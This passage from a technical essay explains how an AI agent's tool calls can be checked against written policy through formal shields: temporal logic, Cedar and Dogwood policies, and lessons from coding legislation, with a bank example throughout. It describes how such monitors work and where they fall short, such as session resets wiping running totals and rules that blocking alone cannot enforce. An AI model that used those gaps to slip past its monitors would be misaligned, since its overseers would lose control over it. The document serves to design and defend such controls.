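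Rewriting a requirement can make its translations agree by changing what it means. One requirement stated that a pump delivers anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The rewrite says "exactly the set rate", which removes the option of a set volume. All five translations now agree, but they express a different requirement from the original. This is why human review matters, and why the reviewer needs to see the original wording next to the new one. A later section covers the problems with using repeated translation to test whether a formula is correct.

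### Borrowing from statutory interpretation

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) takes methods that courts use to interpret unclear rules and tests them on rules for AI models. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published in 2023 for training Claude. Five open-weight models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The bank's rates of disagreement would probably differ, because most of its rules are narrower and govern tool calls rather than conversation.

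The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If P(y) is the share of judges who reach verdict y, the entropy is

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

With two possible verdicts, D is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. A 4–1 split among five judges gives about 0.72, and a 3–2 split about 0.97.

One way to reduce D is to tell every judge to read the rule the same way. He and colleagues wrote 12 instructions for this, based on legal theories and canons, the rules of thumb courts use to interpret statutes. One instruction was to read the rule narrowly, by its text, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose. They tested the instructions on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For all five, entropy was highest or nearly the highest when judges got no instruction, but which instructions helped depended on the rule.

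Judges who apply the same canon of interpretation can agree and still be wrong. The omitted-case canon tells a court not to add what the legislature left out. Under that canon, an identity check under R1 would never expire. A judge who read R1 by its purpose would probably require a recent check. Either canon would give the bank a consistent answer, but only the owner knows whether the time limit was left out deliberately.

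He and colleagues also tried rewriting the rules, using one model to judge conversations under each of the 12 instructions and another to search for wording that reduced the disagreement. A rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and other cruelty became a rule that they "must not promote or condone" them, and its average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet a response that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the new version, while it arguably violates the original by failing to oppose anything. This may partly explain why the judges agree so often, since most conversations don't involve torture. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes judgments more consistent but does not guarantee that they match what whoever wrote the rule intended.

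Two other legal practices they describe may be more useful to a bank. Legislatures leave records of their debates, which can help a court work out the purpose of an unclear statute. A bank could similarly record the purpose of each rule. Courts also follow their own earlier decisions. If the bank decides that a customer's AI assistant does not count as "another person" under R4, it should record the decision and its reasons so that the next translator does not quietly decide the opposite.

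## What the coding of legislation has taught

Computer scientists have been turning statutes into programs for more than forty years. They have faced much the same choices as the bank's translator, but with texts far longer than six rules and usually without being able to consult the author.

### The British Nationality Act

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-known early attempt to code legislation. The Act, passed in 1981, defines who is a British citizen. In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages without expert legal help. The complete translation has about 500 rules, written for the programming language Prolog. A Prolog program consists of facts and "if" rules, and running it means searching for a proof.

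Section 1(1) of the Act covers people born in the UK after it came into force on 1 January 1983. Such a person is a citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent was a citizen or was settled in the country. In simplified form:

citizen(x) if born-in-UK(x, d) and d ≥ 1 January 1983 and parent(z, x) and (citizen(z, d) or settled(z, d))

Here d is the date of x's birth. Prolog works backwards from the conclusion. To show that someone called Peter is a citizen, it tries to prove each condition. If no rule or stored fact settles a condition, it prompts the user for the answer. In the published example, the user answers questions about Peter's birth and his father, William. The program then confirms that Peter is a citizen and, on request, lists the rules it applied.

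The Act also contains vague conditions, such as being of "good character" or having "sufficient knowledge of English". Sergot and colleagues did not try to define these. The program treats a vague condition as met and attaches it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character", which leaves the judgement to a person. A shield can't give a conditional answer, so the nearest equivalent is to hold the call for human review.

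The programmers treated official discretion in a similar way. One clause lets the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month period to six years if he "thinks fit". They wrote one rule for the ordinary period and another that applies only if the Secretary of State has decided to extend it. R2's formula likewise checks that a supervisor has approved the refund but does not specify when a supervisor should approve one.

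Much of the work was revision. Section 1(3) concerns people who are not citizens under the two subsections before it, so the rules had to record which section had made someone a citizen, and when. Section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry later, so "z is a parent of x" had to become "z is a parent of x on date d", and every rule that mentioned parents had to change with it. According to Sergot and colleagues, how easy a change was depended largely on luck, that is, on how convenient the original choice of predicate had been.

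A translator can avoid some of this by reading the whole policy before choosing the atomic propositions. Verified(a) is enough for R1 alone. If a later page requires a stronger check for callers than for people in a branch, the proposition must also specify which check took place.

### An abandoned baby and a missing record

The most instructive failure came from section 1(2), which covers newborn babies found abandoned in the UK. The Act treats such a baby as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown".

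Prolog handles "not" by negation as failure, which treats "not Q" as true when every attempt to prove Q fails. This usually suits exceptions, because if no exception can be shown to apply to a person, probably none does. But it can give the wrong answer when relevant facts are unknown, such as who a baby's parents are.

1. Prolog tries to prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, and fails.
2. It therefore treats "the baby has no qualifying parent" as true.
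3. That counts as showing the contrary, so the baby is not a citizen.

The Act is meant to produce the opposite result. The programmers fixed this by specifying that showing the contrary requires identifying both parents and establishing that neither qualifies. When the parents are unknown, this proof fails, and the baby is a citizen.

A shield meets the same problem whenever a record is missing. Imagine that the bank adds a rule against transfers from frozen accounts:

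G (transfer(a) → ¬frozen(a))

If the list of frozen accounts is offline, a shield that uses negation as failure finds no evidence of a freeze and allows the transfer. If the identity system is offline, the shield finds no successful check and blocks the transfer under R1. Neither rule specifies what a missing record should mean, so the owner has to decide that for each proposition.

If the baby's parents turn up later and neither of them qualified, the conclusion that the baby is a citizen has to be withdrawn, but the Act makes no provision for this. R1 has a similar gap. Once an identity check has succeeded, O verified(a) stays true for the rest of the trace, even if the bank later learns that the caller is an impostor.

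### Leith's objection

Philip Leith, who moved from computer science to a law school, attacked this work in the 1980s and looked back on the dispute in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010). He mainly objects that legislation has to be interpreted in a social context, and that putting it into "if" rules strips it of its substance. If he is right, whoever writes the rules is interpreting the law without a judge's authority, and may not realize it.

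At least one part of the Nationality Act program supports his view. The Act treats an abandoned baby as if it met the conditions of section 1(1), which would make it a citizen from birth. The exact time of birth is normally unknown, so the programmers used the date someone found the baby. They call this a reasonable approximation, and the difference would rarely matter, but Parliament did not make that choice.

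Some of Leith's other arguments seem weaker, if they concern translation at all. He points out that hardly any expert systems found regular users outside the laboratory, but a system could be perfectly faithful to its source and still go unused. He also blames a simplistic, rule-centred view of law that he traces to Hart, although Hart held that deduction cannot settle debatable cases. Sergot and colleagues had also claimed less than Leith's attack suggests. They wanted to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, and stated that they had not addressed the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning.

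### Catala and rules with exceptions

Statutes tend to state a general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes pages later. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduced a programming language designed around this structure. Each paragraph of the law has its own code beside it, so a lawyer can compare the two, and a programmer can see which code to check when a paragraph is amended. Lawyers helped design the syntax and preferred long keywords to the compact notation that programmers like.

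Catala is based on a prioritized version of default logic. A default has the form a : b / c, which means that if a is true and b is consistent with everything known, then c follows. The prioritized version also ranks defaults by precedence, so an exception can override the general rule.

Merigoux and colleagues illustrate this with section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts some of the profit from selling one's main home. The seller must have owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The general cap on the exemption is $250,000. The table applies the section to a profit of $400,000, assuming nobody involved has used the exemption on another sale in the past two years.

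| Seller | Cap | Taxable profit |
|---|---|---|
| Single person who meets both conditions | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Couple filing jointly, both of whom lived there | $500,000 | $0 |
| Couple filing jointly, only one of whom lived there | $250,000, the sum of what each could claim if unmarried | $150,000 |
| Unmarried widow selling within two years of her husband's death, where the couple qualified for the higher cap just before it | $500,000 | $0 |

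In ordinary logic, "the cap is $250,000" and "the cap for a qualifying couple is $500,000" contradict each other for any qualifying couple. A programmer can repair this by adding "unless the couple qualifies" to the general rule, but must edit the rule again on reaching the paragraph about widows. After a few exceptions, the code for the general rule no longer resembles the paragraph it came from. If the general rule is coded as a default, it stays as the law states it, and each exception is coded beside its own text.

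Agent policies have the same shape. Suppose a later page of the bank's policy exempts standing orders, which R1 as written would block. A translator who works sentence by sentence may write the usual formula for R1 and then a separate permission for standing orders. The permission achieves nothing, because a shield that enforces every formula still blocks the payment under R1. In LTL the exception has to go inside the original formula:

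G ((transfer(a) ∧ ¬standing(a)) → O verified(a))

Here standing(a) is true when the transfer pays a standing order on account a.

Merigoux and colleagues also coded the whole French family-benefits computation, and in doing so found a bug in the state's official implementation. A company with hand-written checks for its agent could look for errors in the same way, by having someone translate the policy again from the text and comparing the results, though a disagreement would show only that at least one version is wrong.

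### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A benefits code is complicated, and one might expect people to agree on a simple rule. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested this with a speed limit. As Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* recounts, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute. Without conferring, 52 programmers each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. They all had the same figures for the car's speed and the legal limit. The programmers were computer science students and the limit was 55 miles per hour, according to Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*

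The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Some of this variation came from how they counted violations. If a sensor takes a reading every second, ten minutes of continuous speeding could produce 600 tickets or one, and the law doesn't specify which because police officers never had to decide. The programs also differed in how much speeding they tolerated. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the programmers had to choose between the letter of the law, which punishes every excess, and its intent, which might overlook small ones. Practical Ethics adds that hills pushed the car over the limit even when the cruise control was set at the limit.

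The researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and she agreed only on the condition that she could build in a back door for herself.

The students had no legal training, and a ticket-counting task exaggerates differences that would matter less elsewhere. A shield can block violations without counting them, but it must count them to report on the agent's behaviour. Five attempts at the same forbidden refund could be counted as one violation or five, so a bank comparing two suppliers' violation rates should check how each supplier counts.

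The researchers' wider argument is a greater challenge to shields. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that inefficiency and indeterminacy in enforcement are worth preserving, partly because people are better than machines at judging a case in context. Hartzog told the 2013 conference that perfect prevention is even more troubling than perfect enforcement. A driver can contest a speeding ticket, but a shield makes the forbidden act impossible.

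That worry is weaker for a bank than for the police. Nobody goes to prison because a shield refused a refund, and some rules, such as R1, protect customers best when applied without leniency. But the bank's staff have probably been bending other rules for years, and the written policy may be tolerable only because they do. R2, for example, might depend on supervisors waving through a refund of $502. According to Robohub's report on the same conference, the legal scholar Harry Surden suggested a sensible remedy for automatic copyright takedowns, which is to make appealing as easy as taking down. For a shield, this would mean letting a customer whose request is blocked quickly reach a person with the power to override it.

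### Language models writing Catala

Translating a section of tax law by hand takes hours, and the French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, so *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) tested whether language models could do it. The dataset consisted of 591 French legal provisions that computer scientists and lawyers had already translated into Catala, with 89 kept for the final test. The models received the text of each provision and the Catala declarations that name the relevant concepts and data types, so they did not have to work out which facts the law depends on.

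| Model | Examples or training | Valid syntax | Similarity to the human translation (CodeBLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No examples | 2.2% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 example | 46.1% | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 examples | 88.8% | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Further training on 416 provisions | 93.3% | 61.2 |

CodeBLEU scores generated code out of 100 by comparing its wording, grammatical structure and data flow with those of reference code. GPT-4.1 was probably trained on almost no Catala, so its score after only a handful of examples is impressive. Today's models would very likely score higher.

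Neither column measures whether the code gives people the right benefits. Lorenzo and colleagues did not run the translations on test cases, because the few available tests covered whole programs. Similarity to the human version is a poor substitute for testing. One model lost points for writing "on or before 30 April" where the human had written "before 1 May", although the two mean the same thing. In another example, the trained Qwen model closely matched the human version but ended the rule's period on 31 December 2023 instead of before 1 October, which would have applied the rule for three months too long.

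The scores may also overstate the models' ability, since the researchers split the provisions at random, which can put neighbouring parts of one statute into both the training and the test set. In the worst published sample, the model left out an exception, a clause beginning "sauf" ("except"), and added a start date that was not in the law. Lorenzo and colleagues see such code as a draft for a lawyer and a programmer to correct together before it is used, which also seems the right use for a machine translation of R1 to R6.

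### The dispute over rules as code

Merigoux and colleagues use "rules as code" for the part of the law that amounts to a calculation, such as taxes, pensions and family benefits. Critics, including COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, doubt that even this part is as self-contained as it looks. COHUBICOL reviewed the Nationality Act program in *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*. The program treats the Act as if no other law affected its meaning, contains no court decisions, and relies on its users to interpret terms that only a court or tribunal can interpret with authority.

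COHUBICOL gives "good character" as an example of a term that the user confirms, which doesn't quite match the conditional answers that Sergot and colleagues describe. But COHUBICOL's point holds for other terms. The user must tell the program whether somebody "was found as a newborn infant abandoned in the U.K.", and a user who thinks a three-month-old counts as newborn will get an unqualified answer that a court might reject.

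One reply is that governments already run the law as code, so refusing to formalise it isn't really an option. Merigoux and colleagues report that France computed its income tax with 80,000 lines in an in-house language that only a few experts could audit. After failed attempts to modernise the French military's payroll, which involves 174 bonuses and supplements, some soldiers' spouses received a paycheck of three cents. Surden made a related point about tax software in the United States, which contains many legal judgements that the tax authority accepts more or less without question. On this view, programmers will interpret the law anyway, and a language like Catala at least lets lawyers see how. I find no good answer to this argument in COHUBICOL's review, but the argument leaves open the separate worry that success with taxes will tempt people to code laws that depend on judgement.

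The other reply is to write the text and the code together. Sergot and colleagues argued that coding a rule exposes ambiguity while the wording can still change, and lets drafters test the rule's consequences before it takes effect. Home Office officials who had worked on the Act made a similar point when they saw the program in January 1984. If the drafters had run the case of the abandoned baby whose parents later turn up, they would probably have noticed that the Act did not cover it.

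Joint drafting does not settle whether the prose or the formula prevails when they differ. Courts decide this for a statute by interpreting its text, but a bank should decide in advance. The formula determines what the shield does on each call, but the owner can still treat the prose as authoritative and any difference as a bug to fix. Without that authority outside the formula, there would be no way to find the formula wrong.

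### Rewriting the rule

Someone coding a statute has to work with the text as it is. Some clauses of the Nationality Act depend on whether a person would have become a citizen if he had not died. Sergot and colleagues found that the main difficulty with these clauses was working out what the drafter had meant. They reconstructed the conditions themselves and wrote extra rules for people who had died, which was slow and still partly guesswork.

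The bank's translator can ask, and the owner can change the policy. Having seen the trouble with standing orders and impostors, the owner could replace R1 with this:

> Except when paying a standing order, make no transfer from an account until you have verified the caller's identity for that account. If the bank withdraws the verification, verify again first.

The new rule is longer, but the translator no longer has to invent an exception or guess what happens when a check is worthless. Employees who read the policy also see the improved version, which they would not if the translator had repaired only the formula.

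This freedom has limits. If R3 implements a regulator's cap, the bank can lower the $5,000 but not raise it, and it can't rewrite the usage policy of the company that supplies its model. The freedom also creates a temptation that coders of statutes don't face, because a bank that finds R5 hard to enforce can replace it in an afternoon with a rule about request forms, without a vote or a public record. Customers who would have received compensation under the old wording may never learn that it changed.

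## Choosing a formal language

After the bank has settled what its rules mean, the translator has to pick a language that can express them. A more expressive language covers more rules but makes the specification harder to analyse, so it makes sense to pick the least expressive one that can state the rules. The choice depends on the wording of the rules and, at least as much, on which facts the shield can look up.

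### Cedar and the current request

Cedar is an open-source access-control language that AWS developed. A Cedar policy specifies a principal (whoever makes the request), an action and a resource, and can add conditions. A request succeeds only if at least one `permit` policy applies to it and no `forbid` policy does. A request that no policy covers therefore fails, one applicable `forbid` overrides any number of permits, and the order of the policies does not affect the result. AWS proved these three properties by automated reasoning.

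R2's $500 threshold takes two policies:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 };
```

This is too strict because it also blocks large refunds that a supervisor has approved. Cedar cannot express "approved earlier" because it evaluates each request without memory of the others. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Cedar deliberately omits loops and stored state to keep evaluation fast and let a program analyze every possible request at once.

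That program, Cedar Analysis, converts policies into mathematical formulas and looks for logical mistakes. In one of AWS's examples, a refund policy requires the customer to be both a gold and a platinum member, so it can never allow a refund. In another, someone adds a condition to the exception in a discount policy. The exception then applies less often, so an order for 73 limited-edition items that used to fail would succeed. Cedar Analysis reports that the new version is more permissive, even though it looks stricter, but it can't determine whether the bank meant $500 or $5,000.

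### Supplying the past as data

R2 can stay in Cedar if another component keeps the history. Before each refund, the gateway could look up the charge in the bank's approvals database and add the answer to the request as a field:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless { context.charge_approved };
```

The "approved" field has to come from the gateway, because if it were an argument of the refund tool, the agent could fill in "true". AWS distinguishes between facts in a user's login token, which the model cannot alter, and the arguments of a tool call, which the model writes.

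The same method works for R3. The gateway queries the ledger for the total that has left the account today, and a Cedar policy forbids the transfer if that total plus the new amount exceeds $5,000. The bank can choose a calendar day or a 24-hour period when it writes the ledger query.

The drawback is that the query now contains part of the translation. Cedar Analysis treats the total as a given number, so it won't detect a query that leaves out direct debits. The policy's owner probably won't notice the omission either, because policy reviewers don't usually read database code.

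### Temporal logic on finite traces

Some facts are recorded only in the trace. If the identity tool returns "success" and the bank doesn't store that result, the shield has to find it among the earlier steps, so the language must be able to refer to those steps.

LTL can do this, but its original version describes traces that never end. An agent's session does end, so work on agents generally uses the finite-trace version, LTLf. The definitions in the first section were also for finite traces. The same formula can mean different things on endless and finite traces. On an endless trace, G F reply means that the agent keeps replying forever. On a finite trace, it means only that the last step is a reply, because the last step has no later one to satisfy "eventually".

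*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a shield called ContrAgent that uses LTLf. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the trace step by step and accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. For R1 and one account, three states are enough: unverified, verified and violated. A successful check moves the machine from unverified to verified. A transfer in the unverified state moves it to violated, which it never leaves. The shield tries each proposed call on the machine first and blocks it if it would lead to violated. ContrAgent builds only the part of the automaton that the session reaches, so checks don't take longer as the trace grows. In one test it added 0.16 milliseconds per call.

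R1 is easiest to write with a past-time operator, and such operators take little computation to evaluate. "Once in the past p" is true at step i if p is true at step i or if "once in the past p" was already true at step i − 1. The shield can therefore store one bit instead of the full history.

Future-time operators make R1 easier to get wrong. The formula ¬transfer(a) U verified(a) looks like "no transfer until verified", but "until" also requires the identity check to happen eventually. A call in which someone asks about opening hours and hangs up would violate it. The refund example from Xiao and colleagues likewise requires an approval to occur even if nobody wants a refund.

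The stricter version of R1 from the previous section, under which the bank can withdraw a verification, needs one more past operator. The formula p S q ("since") is true at step i if q is true at some step j, no later than i, and p is true at every step after j up to and including i. The rule becomes:

G ((transfer(a) ∧ ¬standing(a)) → (¬withdrawn(a) S verified(a)))

A transfer that isn't a standing order now needs a successful check with no withdrawal after it.

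### "That account" and "within a day"

R1's formula had to be a template because, to LTL, "verified account 17" and "verified account 42" are unrelated statements. First-order temporal logic adds variables and the symbol ∀ ("for all"), so a single formula covers every account, including those that customers open tomorrow:

G ∀a (transfer(a) → O verified(a))

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, designed a policy language with a small part of this power. A pattern selects events by their action, arguments, output and success or failure. A temporal form then relates the patterns, and a variable can require two events to share a value. R1 uses the form for precedence:

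prec(transfer with source = x, identity check with account = x and output "verified")

The other five forms cover an outright ban, a required later response, a response within a set number of events, a duty that must be settled by the end of the run, and a ban that lasts from one event until another. A fallback form allows other combinations of "always", "earlier" and "later".

Li and colleagues illustrate the need for shared values with an agent that processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. The agent's instructions require it to validate its estimate of the camera's motion before using that estimate to pick out moving objects. The agent validates only the final output, so the trace contains a validation step, but not for the motion estimate. Each call looks fine by itself. On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of the runs it flagged were real violations.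 A language model drafts VIGIL's policies, so these figures also reflect how well the model translates.

Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators, so O≤15min verified(a) means that a check of account a succeeded in the last 15 minutes. The trace then needs reliable timestamps as well as an order. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) combines the time limits with variables. R3 also needs a sum:

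G ∀a (transfer(a) → sent(a, 24h) ≤ 5000)

Here sent(a, 24h) is the total of all transfers from account a in the last 24 hours, including the proposed one. A simpler language without sums is enough if the shield keeps a running total outside the formula. ContrAgent does this with counters, and its formulas only compare a counter with a limit.

### Datalog and chains of any length

Datalog is a language of facts and "if" rules, much like a restricted Prolog. Its particular strength is recursion, which means that a rule can refer to itself. Suppose the agent summarises a customer's statement, puts the summary in a report and pastes part of the report into an email. Two rules trace the email back to the statement:

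derived(x, y) if copied(x, y)

derived(x, z) if copied(x, y) and derived(y, z)

Here copied(x, y) means that the agent made document y directly from document x. The rules cover chains of copies of any length, which no formula of ordinary first-order logic can do. Of R1 to R4, only R4 involves such chains, and the next section returns to it.

Ordinary Datalog has no temporal operators. Xiao and colleagues point out that Datalog policies in FORGE, an agent shield, can require that something happened earlier but cannot require a follow-up action. Some dialects attach times to facts. In Mangle's *Temporal Reasoning*, for example, a rule can test whether one event ended before another began.

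### Dogwood

Dogwood is an extension of Cedar that AWS released as open source in the summer of 2026. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and a new clause, `when temporal` or `unless temporal`, can refer to earlier events. This version of R2 requires an approval of the same charge in the past 24 hours:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
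unless temporal {
  formerly within 24h Action::"get_approval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.charge: context.input.charge,
    output.approved: true }
};
```

According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood is based on a subset of MFOTL. Before each decision, its interpreter evaluates the temporal condition against the event history and passes the result to Cedar as an extra field. This automates the manual gateway lookup described above, at least for facts in the session's history.

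AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains the main operators. `formerly within` finds an earlier event, `since within` works like S with a time limit, and `count` and `sum` add up matching events. A policy can use `since within` to limit an approval to one transfer by requiring that no transfer has completed since the approval. R2 doesn't specify whether an approved charge can be refunded twice, so the owner would have to decide whether to add a similar limit.

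Every temporal condition needs a time window, which AWS limits to 24 hours. R1 has no time limit, so its Dogwood version will be slightly too strict for sessions longer than a day. The windows also slide with the clock, so they support a cap over any 24-hour period but not one that resets at midnight. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add fixed windows.

The restriction to one session causes more trouble, because the calling application chooses the session ID and can start a new session with an empty history at any time. AWS also ends all open sessions when somebody adds or changes a temporal policy. An empty history does little harm under R1, since the agent only has to verify the caller again, but it resets R3's running total. AWS therefore warns against using such limits as a security control against a determined caller.

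### Permits are alternatives

A translator using Dogwood can also mistakenly write `permit` where the policy needs `forbid`. Suppose the bank writes R1 as "permit a transfer if the caller passed a check" and R3 as "forbid a transfer that exceeds the cap". R3 alone grants nothing, and AWS instructs users to pair budget rules like it with a plain permit for transfers. But one permit is enough for a request to succeed, so the plain permit makes R1 useless. The bank should write R1 as "forbid a transfer unless the caller passed a check".

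AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* appears to contain this mistake. Its example is an agent that trades for private-banking clients. One policy permits a trade if the agent looked up a market price in the last 30 seconds, and another permits a trade if the session's total is below $60,000. The bank wants both conditions to hold. As published, the policies would permit a trade with a fresh price even after the session had exceeded its budget.

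### What the bank loses by using Dogwood

InfoQ reports that a Cedar policy set containing temporal conditions cannot be analysed formally, and that AWS created a separate language for this reason. If the bank added temporal conditions, it would lose the tool that finds contradictory conditions and shows whether an edit loosened a rule.

Temporal logic doesn't always have this drawback. ContrAgent can check its LTLf formulas for conflicts because it reduces each condition to a proposition that is true or false at a given step. The conflicts it checks for include numerical ones, such as one rule that requires at most five calls and another that requires more than seven. Full first-order temporal logic is much harder to analyse, since no algorithm can decide for every formula whether any trace satisfies it.

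The bank can limit the loss by writing its temporal rules only as `forbid` policies and analysing the ordinary Cedar policies separately. Adding a `forbid` policy can't allow a request that was previously denied, so if Cedar Analysis has shown that the ordinary policies never allow a refund above $10,000, that result still holds after the bank adds temporal prohibitions. The analysis doesn't cover the prohibitions themselves, so the bank has to test whether together they block legitimate requests.

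### The bank policy in each language

The table shows which languages can express R1 to R3. Its last column covers an additional rule, that the agent must eventually confirm every refund to the customer. "Yes" means the language can express the rule, though a shield may not be able to enforce it.

| Language | R1, identity | R2, approval | R3, daily cap | Confirm every refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
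| Cedar, request only | No | Threshold only | No | No |
| Cedar with supplied facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| LTLf | Yes, one formula per account | Yes, one formula per charge | Only with a supplied total | Yes |
| MFOTL with sums | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Datalog | Yes | Yes, with number comparisons added | Only with sums added | No |
| VIGIL | Yes | Yes, by listing the amounts above $500 | No | Yes |
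| Dogwood | Yes, for checks in the last 24 hours | Yes, for approvals in the last 24 hours | Only within one session | Not yet |

Cedar with supplied facts is the least powerful language that suffices for R2 and R3, because a bank already records supervisors' approvals and account balances. These records also cover events outside the session, which Dogwood would miss. If a successful identity check leaves no record outside the trace, R1 needs the past-time formula, with a variable for the account. If the bank starts storing each check, Cedar will suffice for R1 too.

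### Why blocking can't enforce "must eventually"

A language can express rules that no shield can enforce by blocking. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider considered a monitor that watches a program run and can only stop it. According to Li and colleagues' summary, he showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

A safety property is a rule that a trace can break only at a definite step, after which no continuation can make the trace acceptable. R1 is a safety property because nothing the agent does after an unverified transfer can undo the violation. The monitor can intervene just before the transfer. Whether a trace satisfies a safety property must also depend on that trace alone, which excludes strict versions of confidentiality that compare what happens under different secrets.

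"Confirm every refund" is not a safety property:

G (refund → F confirm)

Like the citation rule in the first section, this formula can't be broken by an unfinished trace, so the monitor never reaches a step at which stopping the agent would help. Stopping the agent after a refund would guarantee that the confirmation never comes. The monitor could satisfy the formula by blocking every refund, but then the refund tool would be useless.

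A deadline helps only partly. If the agent must confirm the refund in its very next action, a shield can reject everything else, as ContrAgent does. But if the agent does nothing, the shield has no call to block. In ContrAgent's tests on healthcare tasks, the agent sometimes didn't try again after a blocked call, although it could. Its success rate on permitted tasks fell from 90% to 83%. Anand and colleagues don't let the session end until the agent has confirmed the refund, but this has the same weakness.

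A reliable solution needs a component that can act. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, study enforcers that can cause actions as well as suppress them, which changes the set of rules they can enforce. The bank could have its shield send a standard confirmation after each refund. It could also rewrite the refund tool so that one call pays the money and sends the message, leaving the agent no separate message to send. Dogwood can only permit or deny a call. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to let the language express rules about what must eventually happen, but enforcing them reliably would require a component that can act as well as new syntax.

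### Do agent policies need temporal rules?

Hong and colleagues found that only five of 93 enforceable rules needed temporal logic or information-flow control, which suggests that the bank could often avoid Dogwood's overhead. Examples from people who build temporal shields suggest the opposite. Nearly all of the seven controls on AWS's private-banking agent depend on earlier events, and Li and colleagues argue that the hardest violations to spot come from sequences of calls that are each acceptable on their own.

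Part of the disagreement comes from what data each shield can access. A shield without database access has to use the trace to reconstruct facts it could otherwise look up. Hong and colleagues changed the tools in τ²-Bench's airline domain to allow checks against the database, and needed no temporal logic for that domain's policy. Xiao and colleagues, who also used τ²-Bench policies, left out the rules that depend on the database and kept 37, across three kinds of business, that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls.

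Even among those 37 rules, the one that agents broke most conspicuously can be checked without looking at earlier turns. All three policies forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7, now an old model, broke this rule in 97% to 99% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successful.

The choice of policies also matters. Airlines and banks keep databases of bookings and accounts, which already record most of the facts their rules depend on. The dashcam agent creates its motion estimate during the run, and no outside system records whether anyone validated it. Coding agents and agents that pass files between tools probably resemble the dashcam case more than the airline. AWS chose its examples to demonstrate a temporal language, so they are poor evidence of how common temporal rules are.

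Hong and colleagues' result seems the better guide for the bank policy. The bank can start with Cedar and its own records, and add a temporal rule when it finds a fact that exists only in the session.

### Duties that arise from a breach

Guido Governatori argues in *Thou Shalt Is Not You Will* (2015) that temporal logic can give the wrong answer about whether someone has complied with the law. This is because a temporal formula describes what happens on acceptable traces, whereas an obligation can remain in force after someone breaks it, and the breach can create further duties.

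The bank would meet a simple version of the problem if it added to R4, "If you do disclose a customer's information, report it." The obvious translation uses two formulas:

G ¬disclose

G (disclose → F report)

If the shield combines the two formulas into one verdict, the second has no effect, because a trace with a disclosure has already failed whether or not the agent reports it. If the translator keeps only the second formula, disclosure becomes acceptable as long as a report follows.

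Governatori gives a harder example, an imaginary privacy act that forbids collecting personal information without a court order but makes it a defence to destroy the information unread. The act also forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. Suppose someone without a court order collects both kinds, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses collecting the personal information but does not make it permitted, so collecting the medical information is still illegal. If a translator accepts any trace in which destruction follows collection, and treats every action on an accepted trace as permitted, the medical collection will wrongly count as permitted too.

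Reporting a separate verdict for each formula handles the simple case, and both ContrAgent and VIGIL do this. With separate verdicts, an agent that disclosed something and reported the disclosure fails one rule, while an agent that hid the disclosure fails two.

For the privacy act, the translator can add a proposition for the permission itself:

G (collect-medical → permitted-personal)

A court order makes "permitted-personal" true, and destroying the data does not, so the formula gives the right answer. Governatori could fairly reply that the translator has done the legal reasoning by hand and encoded only the conclusion in temporal logic. For a statute with many exceptions, a logic designed for obligations and permissions might be better suited to that reasoning, and the shield could take its conclusions as data, as Cedar did with the approvals.

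The objection matters less for a shield than for an auditor. When the shield blocks a forbidden call, it prevents the breach, so no further duty arises. But a shield can't catch everything R4 forbids, since the agent may reveal a customer's details in a typed reply. The bank still needs a rule for what happens after such a breach, because blocking calls can't ensure that someone files the report.

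## Writing confidentiality rules as limits on information flow

A list of forbidden calls can't express R4. Suppose Ana, a customer, is talking to the agent, and the agent proposes this call:

`send_email(to: "ana@example.com", body: "The balance is $2,310.")`

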